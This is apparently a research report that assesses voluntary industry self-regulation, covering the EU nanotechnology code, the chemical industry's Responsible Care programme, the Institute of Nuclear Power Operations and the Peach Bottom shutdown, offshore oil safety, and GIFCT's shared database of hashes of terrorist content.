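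The objection grew after publication. The fullest account is *Stakeholder's Attitudes towards the European Code of Conduct for Nanosciences & Nanotechnologies* (Grobe, Kreinberger and Funda, 2011), a survey for the EU-funded NanoCode project. Of 296 respondents, 52 disagreed with the accountability principle, more than with any other. One respondent asked whether Albert Einstein should answer for Hiroshima. Others thought the principle suited companies that put products on the market, but not scientists doing basic research. Many wanted to replace "accountability" with "responsibility", and German organisations were united in refusing to discuss adopting the code until the Commission changed the wording.

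The code was voluntary, so the clause created no legal duty, but a cautious research institute still had good reason not to make an open-ended promise about future generations when signing brought no clear benefit. Ruggiu adds that limiting the code to research made the burden look unfair. In the Commission's second consultation, in 2009 and 2010, about three quarters of respondents wanted the code to extend beyond research, including 89 per cent of the researchers who responded.

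#### Awareness and use

The NanoCode survey collected 304 responses between August and October 2010, mostly from researchers and other specialists in seven EU countries, Switzerland, Argentina and South Africa. The number who answered varied greatly by question.

| Statement | Agreed | Answered the question |
|---|---|---|
| I knew of the code before this survey | 156 (52%) | 298 |
| It is a suitable way to put the principles into practice | 178 (75%) | 237 |
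| My organisation has adopted it | 25 (21%) | 118 |
| Our policy guidelines or mission statement mention it | 14 (8%) | 175 |

The 21 per cent is probably too high. If none of the people who skipped the question worked for an adopter, the share falls to 8 per cent. Some organisations had several respondents, so the 25 people may represent fewer than 25 adopters. In the Commission's own consultation, about 19 of 49 respondents said they were applying the code, but people who answer an official consultation are likely to be unusually interested in the code. All these figures are self-reported, and nobody checked whether adopters followed the code.

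Only the Dutch government had formally adopted the code, though 41 per cent of those who answered believed that their own government had done so.

Ruggiu blames much of this on poor communication. The Commission wrote in a bureaucratic style, buried the code in a longer legal document and did not connect the principles clearly to the guidelines. Low awareness supports that explanation. Only about 30 per cent of the broad French sample, which included many ordinary laboratory scientists, had heard of the code. But publicity alone would probably not have been enough. Grobe and colleagues found that the people who knew most about the code criticised it most, and German experts, nearly all of whom knew it, were among those insisting on a revision.

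Many organisations also saw no need for another code. Of 146 respondents, 61 per cent said their organisation already applied other codes or guidelines. This makes it hard to credit the Commission's code with the good practice the survey found. Of those who answered, 48 per cent said their organisation required a risk assessment plan before funding research, which is close to what the code recommended. Some may have introduced this rule because of the code, but others probably had it already or introduced it for other reasons.

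Many of the people the code was meant to guide wanted it to be stricter. About 58 per cent of respondents said voluntary codes needed "teeth", meaning monitoring and enforcement, as did 22 of the 33 business respondents. The business group is small, and favouring sanctions in a survey did not commit anyone to accepting them. Still, their answers are consistent with the position of the DNA companies that later asked for a law to bind their competitors.

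According to CORDIS, the EU's research information service, the NanoCode project produced a self-assessment tool called CodeMeter and a plan for revising the code. By 2014 the Commission should have revised the code three times, but that year Ruggiu was still calling for a clearer version of the 2008 text.

### Retailers and individual companies

The Swiss retailers' association IG DHS instead wrote a code for its members' suppliers in 2008. Swiss retailers had faced public anger over genetically modified food, and Technology Law Source (2008) reported that they wanted to avoid a repeat. The *Code of Conduct Nanotechnologies* set out what members expected of manufacturers and suppliers and was the basis for informing shoppers. Because the law had no specific rules for nanomaterials, the association applied the precautionary principle.

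Unlike the other three codes, this one put commercial pressure on suppliers, who could lose a large customer if they ignored it. According to a notice on Nanowerk, the retailers' market power would probably lead to real enforcement. The notice also promoted the Innovation Society, a consultancy that had helped draft the code and sold a risk management system designed to satisfy it. The prediction is still plausible, because pressure from large buyers has worked elsewhere. The code was also more specific than most. Fiedeler, Nentwich and colleagues (2010), in *Voluntary approaches by industry in the field of nanomaterials*, found that nearly all the other voluntary measures they compared, apart from textile certificates, were open-ended about which uses of nanotechnology they covered.

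At least one respondent to the NanoCode survey said their organisation applied the retailers' code, so the code had some use beyond the association's own publicity. But there is no public data on how many suppliers provided the information or whether a retailer ever rejected a product because of the code.

Companies such as BASF also wrote codes for their own nanotechnology work. One organisation in the NanoCode survey said its internal code already covered research, manufacturing and sales, and another said it had followed such principles "naturally and implicitly" since it was founded. An internal code can shape daily procedures more directly than an EU statement, but outsiders usually cannot verify that the company follows it. In February 2026, *Nanotechnology, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Sustainable Business Practice* noted that little had been published on how specific companies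 handle the challenges of nanotechnology.

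## Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The nanotechnology codes had no outside checks, so there was almost no way to tell whether companies followed them. The evidence on Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety programme, is much better. Since 1987 all but the smallest American chemical plants have had to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release, and the figures are public. The plants supply their own numbers, but the law requires this of members and non-members alike, so researchers can compare the two groups over many years.

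### From Canada to the United States

In the early 1980s Dow Canada measured public opinion at various distances from its plants. People within six kilometres had views about Dow itself, while those farther away judged it by the image of the whole chemical industry. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004), in *Responsible Care*, describe how findings like this convinced Dow and several other Canadian companies that they had to act together.

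The Canadian trade association wrote a one-page statement of principles in 1979. Several members hesitated to sign it, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge might hold them to it after an accident. A 1984 poll showing wide public distrust of the industry, and the Bhopal disaster later that year, persuaded the association to make the statement a condition of membership. It also hoped to avoid stricter regulation that the Canadian government was considering. The association later backed the statement with six detailed codes.

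The industry's main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in 1988, and its members ratified it in October 1989. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. The association wanted to improve its members' safety and environmental performance and, by doing so, their public image.

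### Six codes and no inspectors

American members accepted ten guiding principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution prevention, process safety, workers' health and safety, distribution, the safe use of products by customers, and communication with people living near plants.

The codes specified what companies should manage but not what results they should achieve. The pollution code, for example, called for continuing reductions in waste and releases but set no target for their size. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

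Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had not done so by the time King and Lenox wrote. It relied instead on meetings at which executives compared their progress, an approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". An Australian study, *Policing Pollution* (1994), had already identified free-riding and similar collective action problems as weaknesses of the programme.

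The Canadian association was somewhat stricter. From 1994, a team of industry experts, a member of the association's outside advisory panel and a local resident checked each company's compliance. The association also asked one member company to leave for neglecting its duty to consult the public.

### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox studied about 1,500 American chemical companies and their 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They made up about a tenth of the companies but owned about a third of the plants, and the association's members made most of the industry's output by volume.

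To measure pollution, the researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, based on how much of each a company can spill before it has to take emergency action. The limit is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of the alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size normally released in each branch of the industry in each year. Plants that released more than this received a positive score, and plants that released less received a negative one. A company's score was the average for its plants, with larger plants counting for more. This method avoids penalising a company just for being large or for making something whose production is always dirty.

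Large companies, chemical specialists and companies with well-known names were more likely to be members. They had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Members also tended to work in dirtier branches of the industry and to pollute more than other companies of similar size in the same branch. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join after 1990 or that clean ones left, although the pattern resembles adverse selection. Many of the first participants already belonged to the trade association and had to accept the programme to stay in it.

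From 1990 to 1996, members' scores improved more slowly than non-members'. The difference was small, at 0.045 points a year, but unlikely to be due to chance. It was about 6 per cent of the standard deviation, a measure of how widely companies' scores varied.

King and Lenox also ran a stricter test that controlled for fixed differences between companies, so its result depended on those that joined or left the programme during the period. The estimated gap was larger in this test, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero because few companies had changed status. The study is therefore good evidence that the programme did not speed up members' progress, but only weak evidence that it slowed their progress.

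Compared with the years before 1990, non-members cut their toxicity-weighted releases about 11 percentage points a year faster after the programme began, while members cut theirs less than 2 points faster. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed campaigners' attention towards companies outside it. Other changes in the 1990s could also explain the difference, but only if they affected non-members more than members.

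### Allowing for who joined

Companies chose whether to join, which could bias the comparison in either direction. The programme would look worse than it was if companies joined because they found pollution hard to cut, and better than it was if they joined because they were about to cut it anyway.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to remove this bias with instrumental variables, which are factors that make a company more likely to join but have no direct effect on pollution at the plant under study. In their example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might make membership more attractive to Dow as a whole, which would bring a Dow plant in Louisiana into the programme for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Some companies had only one plant, so the researchers also used other factors, such as whether a company had belonged to the trade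 association before the programme existed.

The method would fail if Dow's engineers took a cleaner process from New Jersey to Louisiana, or if long-standing members differed from other companies in ways the data did not record. The paper's statistical tests found no such problem but could not rule it out.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also used yearly employee numbers to estimate plant size. King and Lenox had estimated plant sizes in earlier years partly from a production ratio that plants report to the government. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger warn that plants may report this ratio inconsistently, since one whose output had fallen by a fifth might enter 0.8, 8 or 80. Employee numbers are also an imperfect guide to output.

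A draft of their study covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. It estimated that toxic air pollution per employee was about 5 per cent higher at members' plants than at similar plants outside the programme, with a plausible range from 2 per cent lower to 12 per cent higher. The published version, from 2013, covered 3,278 plants and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent and its pollution relative to its size by 15.1 per cent. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase offset about four years of that decline.

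The estimate relative to plant size roughly tripled between the two versions, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. But neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average, and the most favourable end of the draft's range is a cut of only 2 per cent.

Membership might increase pollution if it relieved a company of outside pressure. King and Lenox compare membership to insurance, because a company accused of causing harm could point to the programme as evidence that it had followed accepted practice. The draft found some support for this idea. The programme's effect was worst at plants that had been relatively clean, which suggests that some companies used membership as a substitute for cutting pollution further.

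### Accidents

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran reached a much more favourable result in another study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, which counted 304 serious accidents at 2,963 American chemical plants between 1988 and 2001. Each accident killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Members' plants had 1.59 such accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 at other plants.

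Members' plants were larger and more hazardous to begin with, so this comparison is unfair to them. To correct for self-selection, the authors used the share of hazardous air pollutants in each company's toxic releases. Federal law already required companies to cut these pollutants, so accepting the programme's pollution code cost them less. The equipment used to cut them cleans exhaust gases and should have little effect on whether a worker falls or a vessel explodes.

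The table gives the model's predictions for members' plants.

| Accidents per 100 plants a year | Without the programme | With the programme | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 | −2.99 |
| Accidents involving process safety or breaches of rules related to the codes | 6.70 | 0.95 | −5.75 |
| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 | −0.60 |

On these figures, the programme prevented 69 per cent of serious accidents, but the evidence is weaker than for most published findings. The first two differences were significant only at the 10 per cent level, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap that large up to one time in ten. The result for fatal accidents was not significant even at that level.

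The second row of the table also contains an impossible result. The model predicts 6.70 process safety accidents without the programme but only 4.31 serious accidents of all kinds, even though process safety accidents are a subset of serious accidents. The rows come from separate estimates, and the mismatch suggests that the predictions for what would happen without the programme are unreliable.

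In the published version they also matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, which gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. With an actual rate of 1.59, that would be a fall of about 29 per cent from the 2.25 expected without the programme. This figure is more believable, although matching cannot correct for differences that the data do not record.

### How both results could hold

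A plant can have fewer explosions and still release just as much toxic material in normal operation. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that the programme worked for accidents because preventing them was relatively cheap and benefited members directly. Managers could reduce the risk by paying more attention to safety, and the programme encouraged this by requiring internal audits and the chief executive's signature. Workers had an obvious interest in cooperating. Fewer accidents also meant lower insurance and legal costs.

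Cutting routine pollution often required new equipment or a redesigned production process. Much of this pollution was legal, so a company could spend heavily on reducing it and earn nothing in return. A company that prevented accidents kept a much larger share of the benefit it created.

Members also had more reason to press one another about accidents, because an explosion at one company could quickly hurt the others' reputations. This explanation fits both sets of results, but the authors proposed it after seeing them and did not test it separately.

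### What the programme did for its members' reputation

Barnett and King found that accidents did less damage to rivals' share prices after the programme began. The size of the fall depended on which company had the accident. Before the programme, an accident at a member of the trade association did more damage to the rest of the industry than one at a non-member. After 1989 this extra damage disappeared.

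Members' shares were no better protected than those of non-members. When a member had an accident, companies outside the programme benefited from the milder reaction without paying for it. This gave companies a clear opportunity to free-ride. Barnett and King do not fully explain why members stayed, though the largest had the most reputation to lose.

Barnett and King credit better communication. Members held thousands of plant tours, and one city manager reported being less afraid of a local Exxon plant after a visit. The association spent millions of dollars on advertising and improved its emergency centre, which put rescue workers in touch with experts on the chemicals involved. But Barnett and King did not measure how much individual companies communicated, so their evidence for this mechanism is indirect.

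Together with the pollution studies, their results suggest that a scheme can protect its members' share prices without making their plants cleaner. But if the programme did reduce accidents, investors had good reason to treat an accident at a member's plant as a weaker sign of future trouble.

The wider public was harder to persuade. According to Moffet and colleagues, a 1999 survey in Canada found that people still thought the industry did at best a fair job of limiting health and environmental risks. In the United States, a 1995 survey by the trade association found that 35 per cent of the industry's employees did not know what Responsible Care was.

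### The industry's reply

Supporters cite large improvements. *Responsible Care*, a page by SRI Registrar, which certifies members, credits the programme with a 70 per cent cut in emissions and says members' safety record is four times better than the average for American manufacturing. Canadian members reported that their total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, fell by 63 per cent between 1992 and 1999 while their output grew.

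In a draft paper on American chemical plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger report that toxic air pollution per employee fell by 11.8 per cent a year at members' plants in the 1990s and by 2.6 per cent at others. But members' plants began with much higher pollution, which may have given them more cheap ways to cut it. Their advantage disappeared when Gamper-Rabindran and Finger compared plants with similar earlier pollution, size and type of production. The Canadian figures are harder to test because members held more than 90 per cent of the country's capacity, leaving few other companies for comparison. Moffet and colleagues also attribute part of the Canadian reduction to government programmes and legal limits.

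The industry's case for peer pressure is stronger. Canadian chief executives met every quarter to report their progress, and large companies helped smaller ones set up pollution controls. Members and outside observers told Moffet and colleagues that this had spread the cuts across the whole membership instead of leaving them to a few leaders. These are opinions, but members and outsiders shared them, and a similar mechanism may have reduced accidents in the United States.

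Responsible Care also committed its members to many practices years before American law required them. Regulations covered 13 per cent of the programme's activities in 1988 and 75 per cent by 2002, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). These figures don't measure how many members kept their commitments.

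Critics accused the industry of using Responsible Care to delay regulation. In Canada, the trade association cited the programme as a reason not to regulate its members, and lobbied against giving the government stronger powers over toxic substances. Moffet and colleagues conclude that the programme gave the industry more influence over policy, but that its precise effect on the law is hard to establish.

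### Certification after 2005

In 1996, the American association introduced a voluntary review in which people from other chemical companies and the local community assessed a member's management. Customers were not satisfied, and Chemical Processing's *Responsible Care Meets ISO* reported that sceptics considered the review too informal and wanted an independent, accredited auditor.

In 2002 the association announced that every member would need a certificate from such an auditor. Certification began in 2005, and members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007. They also had to report performance data, which the association published on its website, according to Quality Digest. Barnett and King add that new leaders reportedly disciplined some members for lax conduct.

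These changes addressed the main objections to the original programme, but researchers have not found that they improved results. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic examined 1,136 plants over the same years in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* and found no significant effect on accidents either.

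One likely reason is that the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and pursuing goals, not whether its emissions were low. The audits were also infrequent. According to *RC14001 & RCMS*, a guide by the certifier DNV, one of the two available certificates requires an audit only every three years, covering the company's headquarters and a sample of its plants.

The timing may have hidden some of the benefit. Members knew in 2002 that auditors were coming, so they may have improved before 2005, which would reduce the measured change after that date. By then the law also required most of the practices in the original codes, so certification could add less.

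Other evidence suggests that audits of management systems can sometimes help. The association modelled its certificate on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Vidovic and colleagues describe two careful studies in which plants certified to that standard cut pollution more than others. Those plants had volunteered for certification, whereas Responsible Care members needed the association's certificate to remain members. Companies that volunteer for an audit may be more willing to act on what it finds.

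## The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American chemical companies ran Responsible Care for more than fifteen years before independent audits became compulsory for members. Nuclear utilities agreed to inspections much sooner. After part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in March 1979, a presidential commission recommended strict federal standards but also told the industry to police itself. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). By the end of 1980 every US utility that was operating or building a nuclear plant had joined, according to David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident?*

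INPO's coverage was therefore complete, by company and by reactor. INPO has also lasted, and the American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* reports that a developer of new reactor types has joined. But INPO was not clearly ahead of the law, because the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), introduced its own plan for better training and control rooms in the year after the accident.

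The main study of INPO, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), considers it a surprising success for self-regulation. Officials told Rees that before the Three Mile Island accident each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". Rees argues that fear of one another's accidents then united them. Rees sorted the accident's lessons into four themes, which the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* lists as management involvement, normative systems, learning from experience and professionalism. A normative system here sets out what each job in a plant demands of the person who holds it.

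### Inspections, ratings and insurance

*Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, 2011) gives the fullest public description of INPO's methods and considers them as a model for the oil industry. In 2010, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years.

An inspection team has about 20 people. A third are permanent staff, a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that one visit. They spend two weeks analysing the plant's data, two weeks on site, and one or two more writing up their findings and reviewing them with INPO's president. They watch operators in a simulator and, where possible, during real start-ups and shutdowns. INPO avoids checklists because it doesn't want plants to aim only at ticking boxes.

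The plant then has to explain how it will fix each problem. INPO follows weak plants more closely and can arrange help from stronger ones. It shares useful lessons with the whole industry on a private website, after removing the plant's name. INPO also monitors plants between inspections, using data on equipment, power output and incidents, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

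Each site receives a rating from 1, the best, to 5. In 2010 about 40 per cent had a 1, another 40 to 50 per cent had a 2, and 10 to 15 per cent had a 3 or 4. No site had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

Every year, usually in November, INPO's president meets privately with the utilities' chief executives and tells them every site's rating. An executive whose plant has a rating of 4 must explain it on the spot. The oil spill commission says the session is not meant to shame anyone, although Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes it as a forced ranking from best to worst. At a larger dinner, INPO names and congratulates only the plants rated 1. These meetings seem to hold executives' attention. Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was happening at the company's two nuclear reactors but was less sure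 about two of its coal-fired units, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the industry, can read the ratings at INPO's office and charges top-rated sites lower premiums. It also requires reactor owners to belong to INPO or show that they have equivalent oversight. No owner had ever left INPO by the time the commission wrote, and NEIL's board would soon have discussed ending coverage for any that did. A utility would therefore lose far more by leaving INPO than a DNA company would by leaving the IGSC.

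The NRC carries out its own inspections and, unlike INPO, can order a plant to close. The two bodies meet four times a year, and INPO tells the NRC if it finds serious problems at a plant.

Many of INPO's inspectors work for other members, so its inspections are not third-party audits. Its board had 12 chief executives and 2 presidents from member utilities, according to INPO's account in the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it. But the arrangement gives INPO access to experts, because it matches industry salaries, which a government agency usually can't do. The borrowed inspectors also take what they learn back to their own plants.

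### Peach Bottom

In the 1980s INPO struggled for years to change Peach Bottom, a badly run plant in Pennsylvania where the Philadelphia Electric Company operated two reactors. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the plant's history in a confidential letter to the company's board. Austin (1988) forwarded the letter to the NRC on the company's behalf.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO finds declining performance and warns the company's two top executives |
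| December 1985 | INPO inspects early and gives the plant a 5; managers respond defensively |
| April 1986 | Pate meets the two executives privately after an error with the reactor's control rods |
| June 1986 | The NRC criticises the plant's management, and its senior official writes to the chief executive |
| October 1986 | INPO finds some improvement and raises the rating to 4 |
| November 1986 | The NRC's chairman meets the chief executive privately |
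| 31 March 1987 | The NRC orders the plant to shut down because operators have been sleeping on duty |
| September 1987 | INPO lowers the rating to 5 again |
| January 1988 | Pate writes to the board |

Peach Bottom ran for 27 months after INPO's first warning in this chronology. The oil spill commission says a rating of 5 triggers a shutdown, but the plant kept operating for more than a year after receiving one. Insurance did not force a change either. The insurer, NEIL, should have known about the problems, because the company had told INPO in November 1984 to send NEIL every evaluation report. The NRC's criticism and private meetings had been equally ineffective.

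The information that closed the plant came from six General Electric engineers. The company had hired them in late 1986 to make the control room more professional, and the operators resented them. After complaining to managers without success, the engineers went to the NRC. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) dates the tip to 24 March, a week before the shutdown order. The oil spill commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the order. Pate's letter is better evidence because INPO didn't claim credit for the order, though it had good reason to.

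INPO became more effective once the company needed the NRC's permission to restart. At the chief executive's request, INPO formed a panel of five industry advisers, but in August the company submitted a recovery plan to the NRC without properly consulting them. Pate then told a committee of the company's directors that the company's approach to running nuclear plants had not changed. In December the company at first refused to show INPO the files from its internal investigation. When INPO saw them, it found accounts of video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and of one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

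Pate wrote to the board that the company had punished operators and plant managers but apparently nobody at headquarters. He also asked the company to send copies of the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC, so the criticism went beyond the people who had ignored it. Several top executives lost their jobs. The oil spill commission regards this as the moment the industry learned that INPO had real power.

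Most of the financial penalty came from the shutdown, which cost the company about $250 million, including plant modifications and replacement power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The newspaper's earlier story, *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*, reported that the NRC had proposed a $1.25 million fine and also planned to fine 33 present or former operators, the first time it had penalised individuals. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* records that one reactor stayed shut until May 1989 and the other until that December.

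### Whether plants became safer

Analysts often judge nuclear safety by counting unplanned shutdowns. Many of these shutdowns begin with a scram, in which control rods drop quickly into the reactor to stop the nuclear reaction. A scram at high power strains equipment, and each scram relies on safety systems that could fail. The first three rows of the table come from *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020), a report by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body. The last row comes from David and colleagues.

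| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Median unplanned automatic shutdowns per plant | 7.3 in 1980 | 0 in 2000 |
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns, whole country | 285 in 1988 | 44 in 2018 |
| Median share of full output that plants could supply | 62.7% in 1980 | 91.1% in 2000 |
| Average risk of an unplanned outage at 47 older plants (1976–79 = 1) | 0.80 in 1980–85 | 0.51 in 1986–91 |

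David and colleagues studied 5,349 periods of operation at those 47 plants. They estimated the risk that a running reactor would have to stop unexpectedly, adjusting for the time since its last refuelling and the length of its previous outage. This is fairer than just counting unexpected stops, which makes a plant look safe if it spends most of the year out of service. The risk fell significantly at 27 plants and rose significantly at none.

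Most of the improvement was at the worst plants. Of the 15 with the highest initial risk, 12 improved significantly, compared with 3 of the 15 with the lowest. One would expect this if inspectors concentrated on poor performers. Peach Bottom was an exception, as neither of its reactors improved significantly.

Unplanned outages are still an imperfect measure of disaster risk. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island had the lowest outage risk of all 47 reactors before the accident, even though it had the same valve flaw that contributed to the other reactor's meltdown.

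Attributing the improvement to INPO is harder than showing that it happened, because every nuclear utility joined, leaving no American comparison group. David and colleagues could not separate INPO's effect from the NRC's.

Federal regulation is the most serious rival explanation. After the accident, the NRC inspected plants more often, required more detailed reports and, in the late 1980s, closed several plants for years. It credits better safety partly to changes such as having at least two resident inspectors at each site. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* also emphasises regulation and enforcement, along with pressure from protest movements, and says a Republican Congress targeted the rules in the 1990s. Shutdowns kept falling that decade, which suggests tougher enforcement was not the only cause.

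The timing of the plants' improvement fits the reforms better than another possible explanation, that operators simply gained experience. Gains from experience usually slow as plants age, but these plants improved faster in their second decade. Their average risk fell about one and a half times as much between the second and third periods of the study as between the first and second. The reforms could explain this later improvement because new training programmes and control rooms took years to complete.

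Changes in ownership came too late to explain most of the decline. From the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that competed on price. The typical sale was in 2001, by which time the median plant had already gone three years without an unplanned automatic shutdown. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the sold reactors with the rest and found that safety improved after the sales. Serious incidents were too rare for precise estimates, so in a summary for a London School of Economics blog, Hausman concluded only that safety had not worsened and may have improved.

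Hausman's explanation also suggests why INPO had an easier task than some other schemes. An idle reactor earns nothing, so its owner benefits directly from preventing breakdowns. At the 27 plants that improved significantly in the earlier study, avoiding lost operating time saved about $48 million a year in replacement power. A DNA company that screens carefully gets no comparable return. But Hausman warns that reactor owners would not take enough care without a strong regulator, because the law limits their liability for a catastrophe.

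Overall, the evidence supports a combined effect of INPO and the NRC. INPO probably contributed through training, shared lessons and pressure on weak plants, but nobody has isolated its share.

### Secrecy and candour

People who live near a plant cannot see its INPO rating. Peach Bottom's neighbours could not have known that the industry's own inspectors had put it in the lowest category more than a year before it closed. The secrecy has also limited what the public learns from the government. *NRC's Relationship With INPO*, a 1991 report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that on about 12 occasions in two years the NRC had not issued a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately.

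INPO had shared its reports with the NRC since 1982, and in 1984 the NRC refused to release them, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n*. The Critical Mass Energy Project, which wanted the reports published, sued the NRC. The full appeals court sided with the NRC in 1992. ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992) summarises the ruling as allowing the government to withhold commercial information that a company provides voluntarily and would not normally publish. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on that court, dissented along with three colleagues. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1993, according to the Department of Justice's *The Critical Mass Distinction Under Exemption 4* (1993).

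The case for secrecy is that inspectors depend on plant employees speaking frankly about mistakes. The NRC also argued that publication would make such reports harder to obtain. These are good reasons to protect interviews and accounts of near misses, but weaker reasons to hide a plant's overall rating, which need not identify anyone. Publishing the ratings could still lead utilities to contest every finding. INPO also objected, in a letter to the NRC, to the regulator's use of performance figures to compare plants and pressure utilities.

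### The offshore oil industry's attempt

On 20 April 2010 a blowout destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing the largest oil spill in US waters. The oil spill commission urged the industry to create a safety institute like INPO, with rigorous audits by its own staff and experts on loan from companies. It suggested that companies report their scores to their boards and insurers.

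The commission insisted that the new body be separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), which wrote technical standards but was also the industry's main lobbyist. For years, API had resisted a federal requirement for safety management systems. One industry representative told the commission that API's standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator".

API and other industry groups nevertheless set up the Center for Offshore Safety themselves. In 2016 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, were still calling for an independent organisation with no advocacy role, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Report calls for independent offshore oil and gas safety organization* (2016).

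Oil companies also lacked the nuclear utilities' sense of shared danger, at least in public. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* reported that API said a single incident should not cast doubt on the whole industry. Their regulator was weaker than the NRC. The Interior Department had often adopted API's standards as its own rules, and the federal government had no meaningful requirements for testing well cement. Insurance put less pressure on companies too. The law capped an offshore operator's liability for most spill damages at $75 million unless it had been grossly negligent or broken a safety rule, and mutual insurance funds were still only a proposal.

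Some of the obstacles were practical. Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a small number of designs, while drilling rigs move between sites and depend on several contractors. Oil companies worried that inspectors might expose trade secrets and that cooperation might break competition law. But fragmentation alone doesn't explain the result, because nuclear utilities were also fragmented before Three Mile Island. The US industry's safety record also wasn't an unavoidable result of drilling at sea. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in US waters as in European waters, where many of the same companies operated.

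## Shared databases for blocking terrorist content online

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) runs a shared list of known terrorist images, videos and documents that large internet platforms can check their users' uploads against. This is much narrower than the arrangement at INPO, whose members open their plants to inspectors from rival companies. GIFCT is a screening consortium in the strict sense, because competing companies check individual items against a common standard. But the standard covers only what goes on the list, and each company decides for itself what to do about a match.

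### How the database works

Members share hashes, not the files themselves. A hash is a digital fingerprint, a number that software calculates from a file. The same software always produces the same hash from the same file, but nobody can rebuild the file from the hash. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) describes the process:

1. A member finds a terrorist video on its service and calculates the hash.
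2. If the video meets GIFCT's criteria, the member adds the hash to the database, without any information about the user.
3. A second member calculates a hash for each new upload and looks for it in the database.
4. If there is a match, a person at the second company reviews the upload and applies that company's own rules.

Hash matching can find only material that somebody has already identified. The simplest kind of hash also changes completely if a user trims a second from a video. Other kinds tolerate small edits but not large ones. This helps explain why, at the end of 2025, the database held about 2.4 million hashes but only 408,000 distinct items.

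### From four companies to a separate organisation

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced their shared database in December 2016 and founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in June 2017. Terrorist groups were then posting recruitment material on an unprecedented scale, according to GIFCT's *Fighting Terror with Tech*. The companies also faced an explicit threat of regulation that June, when the British and French leaders said they would explore making platforms legally liable for failing to remove such material.

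The database initially covered only images and videos from groups under United Nations sanctions against al-Qaeda and Islamic State. On 15 March 2019, a white supremacist live-streamed an attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. He did not belong to any group on the UN list, so GIFCT needed a separate label for the footage. By the end of 2025, 90,772 hashes carried that label, a sign of how many versions people had circulated.

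GIFCT then widened its criteria to include attackers' own footage and, after a review in 2021, their manifestos. It also created a procedure for alerting members during an attack. GIFCT (2025) counted seven uses in 2024, and there were 14 in 2025. Most were only for sharing information, but two of the 14 allowed members to add hashes of the attacker's footage to the database.

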